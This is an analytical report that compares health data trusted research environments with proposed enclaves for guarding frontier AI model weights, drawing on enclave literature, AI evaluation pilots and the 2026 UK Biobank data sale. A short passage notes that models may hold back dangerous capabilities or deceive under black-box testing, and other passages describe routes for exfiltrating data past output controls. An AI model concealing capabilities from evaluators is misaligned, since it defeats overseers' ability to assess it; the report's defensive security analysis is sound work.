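# Health data enclaves and AI model weights: the difference in the attackers each must stop

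## What a health data enclave is, and why it is proposed for AI model weights

A health data enclave is a secure computing environment where approved researchers can analyse patient records but may not take them away. In Britain it is usually called a trusted research environment or secure data environment; "data safe haven" and "virtual data enclave" mean much the same. Universities, health services and statistical offices run them, and similar environments hold census and genomic data. Since 2022 several groups have worked on a comparable arrangement for the weights of advanced AI models, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

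Enclaves replaced a practice called "data release". According to *Trusted Research Environments*, a guide from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data, the bodies that hold patient records used to approve a project, cut the dataset down and send a copy to the researchers, who analysed it on their own machines. In 2020 the UK Health Data Research Alliance published a green paper that reversed this, so that the data stays in place and analysts reach it over a secure remote connection. HDR UK favours enclaves because they offer consistent handling, richer data for researchers and openness to the public, but it does not claim that data release was less secure. It names two risks for an enclave to manage: unauthorised access, and re-identification, which means working out whose record an unnamed record is.

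### One researcher's path through an enclave

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether people over 60 who take a certain drug go into hospital with heart problems less often than those who don't. She needs a table with the age, medicines and hospital admissions of 5,000 patients. The example comes from *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 22 people from enclave operators, most of them British, about how they work.

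A researcher first submits an application stating her purpose and plan of analysis. The operator's staff read it by hand, which can be slow. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, cite waits of 8 to 15 months at three British health data providers. The operator also wants to know who she is, because access goes to named people on approved projects. She takes training in handling data and signs an agreement that sets out the rules and the consequences of breaking them.

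Meanwhile, the staff prepare her table, which includes only the columns her project needs. They replace patient identifiers with codes used only in her project, which makes it impractical to join her data to a colleague's. They also make other details less precise, for instance by giving a year of birth instead of a full date.

When the researcher logs in, she sees a remote desktop running on a computer in the operator's data centre, with ordinary statistical packages on it. Her laptop displays the screen, but the records stay in the data centre. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes several examples, including the UK Data Service's Secure Lab, which blocks every download.

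When she has a result, she can't email it to herself. She asks for particular files, and a member of staff, sometimes together with the data's owner, reads them before they leave, which is called output checking. Rows about individuals almost never pass, even with codes in place of names. Tables pass if every cell covers enough people. Of the 22 operators whom Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed, seven set the minimum at five, two set it at ten, and eight vary it with the study. Checkers also look for tables that identify someone when combined. If one table counts 41 patients on the drug in a district, and another counts 40 in the same district without one village, subtraction shows that the village has a single patient on the drug. They also look for data that someone has hidden on purpose, such as white text on a white page. A researcher who asks for something she may not have can expect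 a review, a formal warning and perhaps retraining. If her table passes, the staff release it and she publishes it, while the 5,000 rows stay in the enclave.

Some systems go further and do not show the researcher the real records. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, gives her dummy data for writing her analysis script; after a review, the script runs on the real records. MORF, a system for data from online courses, accepted code in a similar way and returned only common measures of predictive accuracy. Its users struggled to plan analyses or fix errors because they could not see the data. Ito and colleagues distinguish remote-desktop enclaves, which rely on trust in the researcher, from systems like MORF, which rely on their own restrictions. They think that ordinary enclaves depend too heavily on the researcher's good character once she is inside. The distinction matters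 a good deal for weights.

Operators often organise these decisions with the Five Safes, a scheme from Britain's Office for National Statistics that breaks a decision about access into five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the operator rely on these researchers to follow the rules?
- Safe data: how easily could someone recognise a person in the records?
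- Safe settings: does the environment prevent unauthorised access, loss and misuse?
- Safe outputs: could the results that leave reveal anything about an individual?

Some operators now use seven questions, adding one on computing and one on the return of data. None of the seven covers who an attacker might be or what resources they might have, though "safe settings" comes closest.

### Weights, and why a chat window is not enough

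A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to drop its safeguards.

Most people outside an AI company can use a model only by typing something and reading the reply, which evaluators call black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes two deeper levels. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives everything, including the weights and the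 activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

Researchers want the deeper levels of access because a model that gives a harmless answer may lack the dangerous knowledge or may be holding it back under test, and its replies alone often can't show which. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, lists suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and poorly removed hazardous knowledge among the things that black-box testing cannot reliably detect. A researcher with access to the activations can look for a pattern that accompanies deception, or shift the activations in a chosen direction and see how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that purely black-box evaluations can "produce misleading results". A laboratory's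 own staff need the same access for interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access for third parties as "currently highly limited", with even black-box access at the developer's discretion. Fear of theft is a large part of the reason, and weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, weights included, turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had applied the data release model to weights, and approving the recipients gave no protection once the files were on other people's machines.

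### Sending the code to the weights

An enclave could let researchers work with the weights without moving them. They would submit code to run next to the weights and receive only the results.

Parts of the idea are several years old. In 2022, Toby Shevlane presented "structured access", which *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes as an emerging paradigm for deploying AI safely. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager called for research interfaces that expose more of a model than commercial ones do. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a working service of this sort. A researcher writes an experiment as a graph of operations on the model's internals, sends it to a remote server that hosts the model, and receives the results. The main benefit is to spare researchers the cost of the hardware. NDIF is good evidence that such remote experiments are practical. But it hosts open-weight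 models, which anyone may download, so it is no evidence that a remote service can keep weights from being stolen.

Most work on secret weights uses hardware enclaves, and the shared word "enclave" causes confusion. A health data enclave is an organisation with staff and rules, and it can run on ordinary chips, while a hardware enclave is a feature of a processor chip. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt whatever leaves the processor, so an attacker who has broken into the server cannot read the contents of its memory. The chip can also sign a statement of the software it is running, in a process called attestation, so that a remote party can check the software before sending it anything.

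In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested a hardware enclave that held both a model and the material used to evaluate it. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied evaluation code and a set of biology questions. The enclave certified that it ran only the code both sides had approved. The run took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). It was a rehearsal, since the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public.

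*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test with a secret model, in which evaluators ran unpublished prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a hardware enclave in Google's cloud. Each side uploads its assets and reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. The weights stay hidden from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. Medicine used a similar approach earlier, with a related platform, MedPerf, that tests medical AI on patient data that never leaves the hospital. Ito and colleagues built their system for pupils' records on PySyft, the same software used in the Gemini test.

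Trask and colleagues describe an untrustworthy cloud provider who might look at a customer's data or fake the results. In this pilot, though, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a prying provider threatened the evaluators' prompts but hardly the weights, which Google held throughout. The weaknesses they acknowledge also mostly affect the evaluators, who could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on an attestation signed by Google's own services. The weights needed protection from the evaluators, which came from the approval of code and from software that allows no remote login, and the paper does not discuss theft by outsiders.

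Other designs give evaluators deeper access to the model and focus more on preventing theft. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a system in which auditors can record and alter activations while controls restrict and monitor what they export. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, name leakage of weights and architecture as the main reason laboratories refuse deeper access. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so this is a vendor's account, and the trial used an open model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design with a formal threat model and an export channel that limits how much anyone could extract, but nobody has yet built the layer that would expose the model's internals to evaluators.

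Two documents propose controls to protect model weights from state attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is named after the highest of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to withstand the most capable governments' best operations. It calls for "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that are each contained in one building. All work that touches the weights takes place there, only authorised software runs, and the rate at which data can leave is capped. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main threat in model theft. Their remedies include hardware enclaves, session logs, personnel screening and "no-export environments". The last of these is the central control of a health data enclave.

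### Adversary models

Whether it belongs on that list depends on the adversary model, a description of who may attack a system, with what access, skill, money and aims, and which attackers are left out. The exclusions are easy to overlook, but they often determine the answer.

A rule that every cell in a released table must cover at least five people stops some attackers but not others. Suppose a newspaper reader knows that her neighbour is 93 and takes the drug. If a published table had a cell for patients over 90 with one person in it, she could learn whether he had been in hospital. The rule stops her, whatever her skill, because the information isn't in the table. But an attacker who has stolen the database administrator's password can copy all 5,000 rows without asking for a table, so the rule doesn't stop him, and raising the minimum from five to ten wouldn't either.

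Hardware enclaves raise the same issue in a less obvious form. Trask and colleagues hold that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the protection. ANSSI (2025), the French government's cybersecurity agency, finds that the technology makes attacks harder and adds a significant layer of defence, but is not secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks". Several of the people behind the Gemini pilot work for Google, which sells the cloud service. ANSSI has no such product, so its caution deserves weight. The two assessments hardly differ on a curious technician who dumps a server's memory, but they disagree about whether enclaves can stop a determined one.

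Health data enclaves may have been built to stop careless or curious insiders rather than thieves who work for a state. If so, copying them to protect AI model weights would bring over controls designed for the wrong attacker. Some evidence supports this view. Operators respond to improper requests with a warning and retraining, and Arenas and colleagues, whose design sorts research into five tiers of sensitivity, regard researchers who dodge the rules for convenience as colleagues, not adversaries. But output checkers also look for data hidden on purpose, and the design by Arenas and colleagues covers deliberate attacks. A system may well also resist attackers its designers did not consider.

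This report starts with what the designers of enclaves wrote about attackers and checks it against actual breaches. It then describes the attackers who want weights and compares the two assets by what a thief gains from each and how much he has to copy. Finally, it assesses each of the enclave's controls against each attacker, and works out what a laboratory would have to add to defend against states and how those additions would burden its researchers.

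## Establishing which attackers an enclave was designed to stop

Readers often have to piece together which attackers an enclave can stop. In the *Anonymisation Decision-making Framework*, Mackey, Elliot and O'Hara (2016) argue that guarding against re-identification requires a clear idea of what one is guarding against, and so requires studying the data's surroundings as well as the data. Operators don't always write down what they are guarding against. HDR UK, for instance, lists nine roles for the people who run and use an enclave, but its guide describes no attacker.

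Even when a paper doesn't describe the attacker an enclave was designed to stop, readers can usually infer who that attacker is from the breaches the paper lists and the work it assumes others have done. The controls are also evidence, because if a rule works only on people who intend to obey it, whoever wrote it expected people of that kind.

### Accidents, workarounds and attacks

Arenas and colleagues explicitly name attackers in their 2019 design, which covers commercial and government secrets as well as personal data. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. They ask an institution to plan for accidents, deliberate attacks and "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher gets round a security rule to make her work easier.

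Suppose the epidemiologist with the 5,000 patient records finds her remote desktop slow. She has a deadline, so she copies the table to her laptop and finishes at home. She wants only her result, but the table is now on a machine the operator doesn't control, and someone may steal the laptop.

The paper puts part of the blame on institutions. Rules that are stricter than the data requires, or that plainly don't work, produce "security fatigue", and researchers start to see every rule as an obstacle. Many of these researchers can program, so they can bypass many of the controls. The paper therefore proposes mild remedies, namely training and barriers that make it inconvenient to break the rules, even where a determined person could get past them.

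The same reasoning leads them to hold that classifying data too strictly raises the risk of a breach, because it drives researchers to workarounds or out of the enclave altogether. They even accept moral responsibility for breaches by researchers who chose not to use the facility. The argument is sound for colleagues, but inconvenient security doesn't make a thief more dangerous.

The paper also covers deliberate attackers, though at less length. Research institutions have to be open about the data they hold and the work they do with it, so the design assumes that adversaries know both, and also know how the institution secures the data. That assumption would be unnecessary if the design were meant to stop only careless colleagues.

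### Who appears at each tier

Arenas and colleagues assign a tier to a "work package", meaning the data, the planned analysis and its expected results, because two harmless datasets can become sensitive once someone joins them. Tier 0 holds public data, and Tier 1 holds data that the team intends to publish or could publish safely. For each of Tiers 2, 3 and 4, they state what they expect to go wrong.

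At Tier 2 they expect no enemy. It takes records whose names have given way to codes, provided that the people classifying them have strong confidence in the coding. The main risks are workaround breach and the mistaken belief that the data is anonymous when someone could in fact re-identify it. The recommended rule on copy and paste fits this picture: users promise not to paste data out of the enclave, and the software need not stop them. (The institute's own implementation did block it.)

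Defence against outside attackers begins at Tier 3, which takes most personal data and the more sensitive kinds of commercial information. This tier is meant to withstand attackers with "bounded capabilities and resources", including hacktivists, single-issue pressure groups, investigative journalists, competent individual hackers and most criminals. Its stated scope excludes sophisticated, well-resourced and determined actors who make targeted attacks, such as state actors and highly capable organised crime groups.

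Most health research falls at Tier 3 or lower, where the institution does not undertake to keep a state out. The authors expect most datasets to belong at these tiers, and they put a new dataset into a Tier 3 environment while people decide its tier. The epidemiologist's table would stay at Tier 3 or, if everyone trusted the coding, move down to Tier 2.

Tier 4 is for personal data whose disclosure would seriously threaten the safety, health or security of the people it describes, and for commercial or national security data that states or serious organised crime are likely to attack. Its definition includes a significant risk that hostile actors will penetrate the project team, so the attacker may be one of the approved researchers. The weights of a leading AI model fit Tier 4 well, since Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups as a main threat in model theft.

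If anyone involved thinks the data might be Tier 4, the advice is for all parties to reconsider whether to proceed with the project at all, and to establish the data's legal sensitivity before moving any of it.

| | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected trouble | Workarounds, false confidence in anonymisation | Hackers, journalists, activists, most criminals | States, serious organised crime, infiltration of the team |
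| Where users connect from | Institution's network | Restricted network | Restricted network |
| User's device | Any, including her own | Managed by the institution | Managed by the institution |
| Room | Any | Research office with controlled entry | Secure room for project members, no phones |
| Copy and paste | Forbidden by rule only | Disabled | Disabled |
| Software packages | Full range, after a delay | Approved list | Approved list |
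| Who approves a new team member | Project manager | Project manager and data provider | Project manager and data provider |

The step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 changes every row, and the paper calls it the most significant step in its scheme. The attacker is far stronger at Tier 4 than at Tier 3, but the only change is a secure room. There the computers are fixed to the desks and phones stay outside, so that nobody can photograph a screen. This is a sensible measure against an infiltrator who has already joined the team, but the approval that let him join is the same as at Tier 3. The room does not protect against a state that attacks over the network or through a supplier.

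The authors write that almost all security measures can be circumvented, so it would be unfair to conclude that they thought a locked room could defeat an intelligence service. Their advice to reconsider suggests that they saw Tier 4 as the limit of their design. Someone who copied the Tier 4 column to protect model weights would be using it for a purpose they discouraged.

### What the designers left to others

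The Turing design covers what happens between the researcher and the data, but not the building, the servers or the organisation's general defences. Arenas and colleagues assume that the institution already has a data centre that complies with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that it follows ordinary good practice such as Cyber Essentials Plus, a scheme from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They call these protections essential but leave them to other guidance.

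The paper treats the management software similarly. Staff would use a web application to create projects, add users and open data stores. Anyone who took over a badly built version might be able to alter every secure data store and the list of who has access to what. The paper describes this as a serious risk and calls for penetration tests (commissioned attempts to break in), but otherwise assumes that the builders will follow best practice.

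Official baselines for health data were similar at the time. In 2019 a platform that handled National Health Service data had to meet ten high-level standards from the National Data Guardian, and a toolkit from NHS Digital let organisations check their compliance. Scotland's charter for its safe havens asked for two-factor login and an audit log at the secure access points, but gave no technical guidance on setting up an enclave. The Turing team searched in detail for such guidance, especially on moving data in and out, found none, and set out to fill that gap.

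So an enclave document may barely mention hackers because its designers relied on the defences that any well-run organisation should have. A certificate for those defences doesn't identify the expected attacker either. Ritchie and Green's *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* describes following ISO 27001 as choosing a system and being able to demonstrate its integrity. It gives this as an example of regulation by principle, where the organisation itself decides how to reach the goal. Two data centres could therefore both comply after preparing for very different attackers.

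For weights, this division of labour matters more than any row in the table. A thief with the administrator's password bypasses the remote desktop, the paste rule and the output checker. A laboratory that copied the enclave and assumed the data centre was secure would have copied only the controls that this thief bypasses.

### Imagined intruders and real researchers

The Five Safes literature began with a hostile view of users and later moved away from it. The scheme dates from 2003, when the board of the Office for National Statistics considered a virtual research data centre for academics. Ritchie (2021), in *Microdata access and privacy*, recalls that twenty years earlier most of the evidence on data access concerned hackers getting into secure datasets and outsiders re-identifying people in open ones. Data managers treated users as potential criminals who would steal valuable data if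 they could, and training consisted of little more than a warning about jail.

Statisticians had a formal model of this attacker, whom they called the intruder. *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, by Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie, describes the standard model. It assumes that the intruder has effectively unlimited time and resources, and a second dataset that covers some of the same people and contains much the same information. He matches the two files to identify people. A data holder can estimate how often he would succeed, compare methods of disguising the records, and alter the data until the estimate is low enough. Eight of eleven papers in a specialist journal in 2017 and 2018 referred to an intruder, an adversary or an attacker.

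This intruder is powerful, but he only tries to put names to the rows of a file that the agency has decided to share. He never breaks into the agency to copy the original. Hafner and colleagues point out that the unplanned release of original data on the internet would be a more realistic worst case, and that no anonymisation can protect against it. Even in its most suspicious period, this part of the literature focused on clever readers of released data.

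Their main objection is that they know of no case in which an intruder maliciously misused restricted research files in the ways the standard scenarios describe. One controlled facility recorded three deliberate acts of misuse and about ten mistakes over ten years and some 6,000 user visits, and managers elsewhere told them that this was normal. In all the deliberate cases, researchers ignored or rearranged procedures for their own convenience. In the worst one, a group used a flaw in the controls to download a whole dataset piece by piece over several months, because they wanted it on their own desktops.

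This evidence led the field to a new view of the user as what Ritchie and his co-authors call the "well-meaning idiot", who makes mistakes and avoids instructions he dislikes but does the right thing when someone convinces him that it is right. Ritchie reports that this view now shapes system design as well as training. *Using pedagogical and psychological insights to train analysts using confidential data* (2023) describes the British course that the Office for National Statistics commissioned from Green and Ritchie in 2017, which aims to build trust and a shared sense of community. Green and Ritchie call the risk of malicious misuse by genuine researchers "vanishingly small".

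Ritchie and Welpton argue in *Addressing the human factor in data access* that assumptions made at the design stage shape users' surroundings, and so their sense of the right way to act. A facility that treats people as suspects may end up with users who feel no duty to it. If they are right, adding controls against thieves reduces cooperation as well as causing delay.

Others in the field were also concerned about people who already had permission to use the data. Pienta, Jang and Levenstein, of a large social science archive at the University of Michigan, report accidental breaches, protocol violations and misuse even in well-established restricted-access systems. The US National Academies' *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005) describes legal obligations and penalties meant to limit the risk that researchers with access will disclose data to others.

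### How much the good record proves

The record supports the way that statistical enclaves treat their users. It is weak evidence about thieves.

Even if the facility would have noticed every theft, finding none in 6,000 visits means the true rate could still be as high as about one theft in 2,000 visits, by the usual 95% bound (three divided by the number of visits). It is also doubtful that the facility would have noticed every theft. Hafner and colleagues concede that successful malicious breaches may have gone undiscovered, but call the possibility "theoretically true but not practically helpful". They also argue that people in this small field talk freely about their failures, but that would bring to light only the breaches people know about. The months of piecemeal downloading weaken their argument, because although the group had a harmless motive, a thief could have used the same flaw.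 UK Biobank, which the next section covers, is a harder test of the same optimism.

Green and Ritchie's estimate also covers only "genuine" researchers, which excludes a person who takes a university post in order to reach the data. Hafner and colleagues answer that an untrustworthy user is a failure of accreditation, and that it is easier to check whether someone really has a social science degree and a university job than to speculate about matching databases. That may be true for a statistical agency, but someone recruited by a state could easily have a real degree and university job.

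Green and Ritchie acknowledge some of these limits. They say that they do not consider hacking by unauthorised users, and Ritchie says that engaging with users does not protect against malicious misuse by authorised ones, which he leaves to "other measures". Ritchie also wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, and he and Green designed the training whose philosophy it defends. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the conclusion has had less independent testing than the number of papers suggests.

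The best evidence that the view of users as trustworthy depends on the asset being protected comes from the same school. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues consider a user who hides raw data in the results he asks to take out. They dismiss this threat for ordinary statistics because hiding records in a regression table takes a lot of effort, carries a high risk of discovery and brings little reward, and they see no evidence that anyone has done it in an enclave.

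They change their minds when they consider a researcher who wants to take out a machine-learning model trained on the data, and now call the user who hides data a "meaningful (non-negligible) threat". Such a model may contain millions of parameters in a file that no human can read, and some types routinely store part of their training data. The data may consist of images or genomes, where a whole record has value, so even one could be worth hiding. Techniques for hiding data in models exist, and they know of no clear way for an enclave's manager to check whether someone has used them.

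Hospital records and model weights differ in their value to a thief and in how hard it is to inspect what leaves the enclave, even when the researchers are the same. An argument for trusting vetted analysts with hospital records therefore doesn't apply to vetted analysts with model weights unless someone shows that the temptation to steal and the exit checks are similar.

### The case for assuming malice

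Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, criticise the Five Safes on computer security grounds. Their main complaint is that the scheme has people judge whether something is "safe" without specifying from whom. They contrast it with cryptography, where a specification states that a key of a given length will hold until a certain date against an attacker of a certain level. The Five Safes has nothing similar, so an organisation can call its data safe without meeting any particular technical standard.

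The strongest criticism is of "safe people". Defence and intelligence agencies spend heavily on vetting, yet some of their vetted staff still betray them. Motives also change after vetting. A user who is merely curious about a neighbour or a former partner can also cause a breach, and the temptation grows as the chance of being caught shrinks.

Defenders of the scheme treat the five questions as dials, so an organisation can turn up one control to make up for a weaker one. Culnane and colleagues test this by considering a poorly vetted user. A stricter remote setting doesn't help much, because he can record his screen and extract the data with software. More careful project approval fails because he writes the project description himself. Checks on outputs may not stop him from releasing sensitive data. Culnane and colleagues conclude that the scheme is more like a house of cards than a set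 of dials, and that the vetting of people is one of the controls the others rely on.

This criticism goes too far in places. The authors accept that a remote enclave reduces the risk of losing the whole file through a stolen machine or a targeted attack, and that copying by screen would be costly and risky. Their examples of betrayal come from defence and intelligence agencies, not research enclaves. Ritchie and Green would agree with part of the criticism. They write that the Five Safes is a framework for thinking that does not state a solution, and that using it guarantees nothing.

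Both camps assume that the user matters more than the other controls. Ritchie and Green cite with approval an argument that it is a mistake to restrict outputs for fear of misbehaviour, because the real problem is the researcher's training. Culnane and colleagues fear that one bad user defeats the other controls. The two camps disagree about how often bad users get in, which for model weights depends on how hard someone is trying to place one. Culnane and colleagues also mention an outsider who has taken over an honest user's computer. Better vetting would never catch this attacker, because the user's identity, training and project are all genuine and the login looks normal.

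### PeQES, a design that does not trust the researcher

Some designers have built systems to stop dishonest researchers. Meißner, Engelmann and colleagues (2021) present *PeQES*, a platform for psychology surveys, with a written threat model of the kind that the Five Safes literature lacks. They accept that most researchers mean well but model all of them as fully malicious.

The platform never lets the researcher see an individual answer. She submits her questionnaire and the script that will analyse the answers. An ethics board reviews both, checks the platform's hardware enclave by remote attestation, and signs its approval. Participants' browsers check the signature and encrypt the answers for the enclave. When the survey closes, the enclave runs the signed script exactly once and gives the researcher only the output.

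Allowing only one run prevents the subtraction trick that output checkers look for in tables. Without this limit, an attacker could run the script on one random subset of participants after another and reconstruct individual answers.

The design protects against less than the phrase "fully malicious" suggests. The paper is mostly concerned with scientific misconduct by a researcher who wants to publish and might choose a hypothesis after seeing the data, drop inconvenient participants or invent rows. It also considers a researcher who looks up individuals for personal reasons. It assumes that the ethics board is honest and that nobody can breach the hardware enclave, and it puts attacks on the chip's confidentiality out of scope. It also assumes that the company or university running the platform may try to extract data, but only when it is unlikely to be caught. The design is therefore much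 stricter than an ordinary enclave towards the researcher, but no stricter towards a state that can attack the chip or recruit a member of the board.

The paper acknowledges problems with its weakest step, the review of the script. Many ethics boards have never reviewed code, and even a computer scientist may struggle to tell whether a script does only what it appears to do. A script might also break out of the software that confines it. The paper's fallback is a restricted language made of building blocks that experts have already audited. Scripts in this language are easier to review but can do less.

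Analysing 10,000 responses took 72.4 seconds in the enclave against 4.6 seconds outside it, which was a bearable slowdown. The larger drawback is that the researcher can't explore the data. The authors defend this restriction on the grounds that psychologists should fix their analysis in advance anyway. People who study the internals of AI models usually can't do that, because what they try next depends on what they have just seen.

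### How far the claim holds

One claim about enclaves is that they were built to stop careless or curious insiders, not state thieves. These documents support the part about states. Arenas and colleagues explicitly exclude state attackers from the threats covered by the tier where most sensitive research takes place, and they discourage work that would attract such attackers. Writers on the Five Safes hardly discuss them.

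Designers of health data enclaves did not ignore outside hackers. The Turing paper lists several kinds of hacker and describes tighter controls on the network, devices and software to match. For other enclaves, a document written by someone else covered defence against hackers. Data managers also once thought of their users as thieves, but dropped the idea because they found so few thieves among them.

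These enclaves combine specific protection against honest people's mistakes and shortcuts with general protection against ordinary criminals. Malicious insiders fall between these two groups. The sources all mention them, but the Turing design adds only a secure room to guard against them, and the Five Safes literature mostly relies on their being rare.

### Questions to put to an enclave's documents

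Anyone who has to judge a particular enclave, for patient records or for weights, can start with these:

- Whom do the authors expect not to stop? A list of attackers with no exclusions is a bad sign, because every design has some. If the authors name no attackers at all, the enclave's resistance to states is simply unknown.
- What do they assume that others have secured? The usual candidates are the data centre, the cloud provider, the chip, the administrators and the reviewers. For each, somebody should be able to produce a document that names an attacker.
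- What does the highest tier add to the one below? Compare the lists of controls line by line. A tier with a stronger enemy and nearly the same controls is a label.
- Which controls still work if an approved researcher is lying? Then ask again for an honest researcher whose laptop belongs to someone else.
- Could the evidence of good behaviour have revealed a thief? Ask what he would have gained from the data, and how the operator would have noticed him.
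- What was leaving the enclave when the authors wrote? Rules for tables that a person can read may fail for a file of a million numbers.

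## Checking the design against breaches of health data

If enclaves mostly face careless or curious insiders, their incident records should contain mostly mistakes and shortcuts. The incidents that Hafner and colleagues counted fit this pattern. More were mistakes than deliberate breaches, and none were malicious, but the count covers only one facility.

An operator's count of breaches leaves out those it never noticed, and gives a mislaid printout the same weight as a copy of the whole dataset. UK Biobank (2026), a British charity that holds health records, questionnaires, blood measurements and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, counts re-identifications instead. In 14 years it has learned of none made without the volunteer's cooperation. That may well be accurate as far as UK Biobank knows, but copies of its data were on sale by the spring of 2026, and someone who recognises a colleague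 in a copied file has no reason to report it.

### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 a researcher who asked for anonymity, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three seemed to offer the records of individual volunteers.

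On 23 April, government minister Ian Murray told MPs that at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). It held no names, addresses or telephone numbers, and the vendor did not believe that anyone had bought the data before the listings came down. TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China* quotes Murray describing the event as "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organization". UK Biobank's chief scientist, Naomi Allen, blamed "rogue researchers".

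UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported in June that UK Biobank could trace the files because it gives each project different coded identifiers, and those in the files matched the ones it had supplied to particular projects. For two of the listings, a seller's screenshot was enough to make the match.

| Data traced to | What the seller offered | How it left, according to the institutions |
|---|---|---|
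| Second Xiangya Hospital | Tables on all 500,000 volunteers, with diagnosis codes | A postgraduate outside the approved project used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital (screenshot) and Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital (dataset) | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a sample table | No explanation by June |
| Tongji Hospital | Tables with some health outcomes | A temporary employee outside the approved project used a registered researcher's account |

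The minister was right that nobody broke in. But his phrase suggests that accredited people took the data, and in the two cases with an explanation, the person using the login was not accredited and had not gone through UK Biobank's checks or training. The committee leaves open whether the registered colleagues lent their logins or failed to guard them.

These sellers were dishonest insiders of modest skill, a type described in the Five Safes literature as too rare to design for. They offered other people's medical histories for money, although the committee says it does not understand their motives or who stood to benefit. They were hardly sophisticated, since they advertised on a public website and showed potential buyers traceable samples.

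UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed its research platform, so the three known sales amount to roughly one per 9,500 researchers. Green and Ritchie could fairly call that a very low rate. But a low rate is reassuring only when each incident is small, and one of the three sales apparently included data on every volunteer.

### Whether the data left through the platform

From 2012 UK Biobank released data to researchers, who promised to delete their copies when their project ended. In 2021 it opened a cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform, where all researchers could work on genome data too large to download. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for all its data. If the sellers had used an old download, their listings would be another example of the weakness of data release, and we could learn nothing about enclaves from them.

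The committee believes that in all three cases someone altered the data and then exported it from the platform. By August 2024, every file supplied by UK Biobank was marked non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they need their results for publication. So anyone could open a supplied table, change it, save it as results and download it. A written rule forbade this, but no person or program checked files before download.

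The evidence for this route has gaps. The heads of the projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji say that the culprits used the platform, but UK Biobank cannot verify this. The Second Xiangya project had run for several years and had also downloaded data under the old arrangement, so the culprits may have taken an older copy. The head of the Beijing project obtained the seller's dataset, which turned out to belong to a different project in Shanghai, but the identifiers in the screenshot belonged to his own project. The seller therefore seems to have had material from both. Archived logs might show whether the culprits used the platform, but in June UK Biobank had only begun to read them and warned that they might be incomplete.

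The committee wasn't independent either. All five members hold posts on UK Biobank's own committees, and its secretary, the charity's general counsel, was among the executives it interviewed. On this point, however, its lack of independence makes its finding more credible, because UK Biobank would have looked better if the files had been old downloads, a practice it had already ended for almost everyone. The platform was probably the route in at least two of the three cases.

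Whether an enclave failed therefore depends on the definition of an enclave. The platform had remote workspaces, approved projects and compulsory training, but no output checking. In March, before the sale, the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential described UK Biobank in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) as claiming to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking", with no independent assessment against the Five Safes.

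After the committee reported, medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* compared UK Biobank's version of the scheme with the official one. UK Biobank took "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications, and "safe settings" to mean strict contract terms on data security. The official scheme requires someone to screen outputs before release, and it requires a setting that prevents unauthorised use. A review of publications happens long after the files have gone, and a contract doesn't stop people who are willing to break it. The group is a persistent critic of UK Biobank, but its comparison is correct and anyone can check it.

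UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep records from family doctors off the platform until those checks existed. It had put off manual checking because of the amount of work, which the committee estimates would take more than 80 full-time staff. It preferred to build an automated system, but the sale happened before that system was in place.

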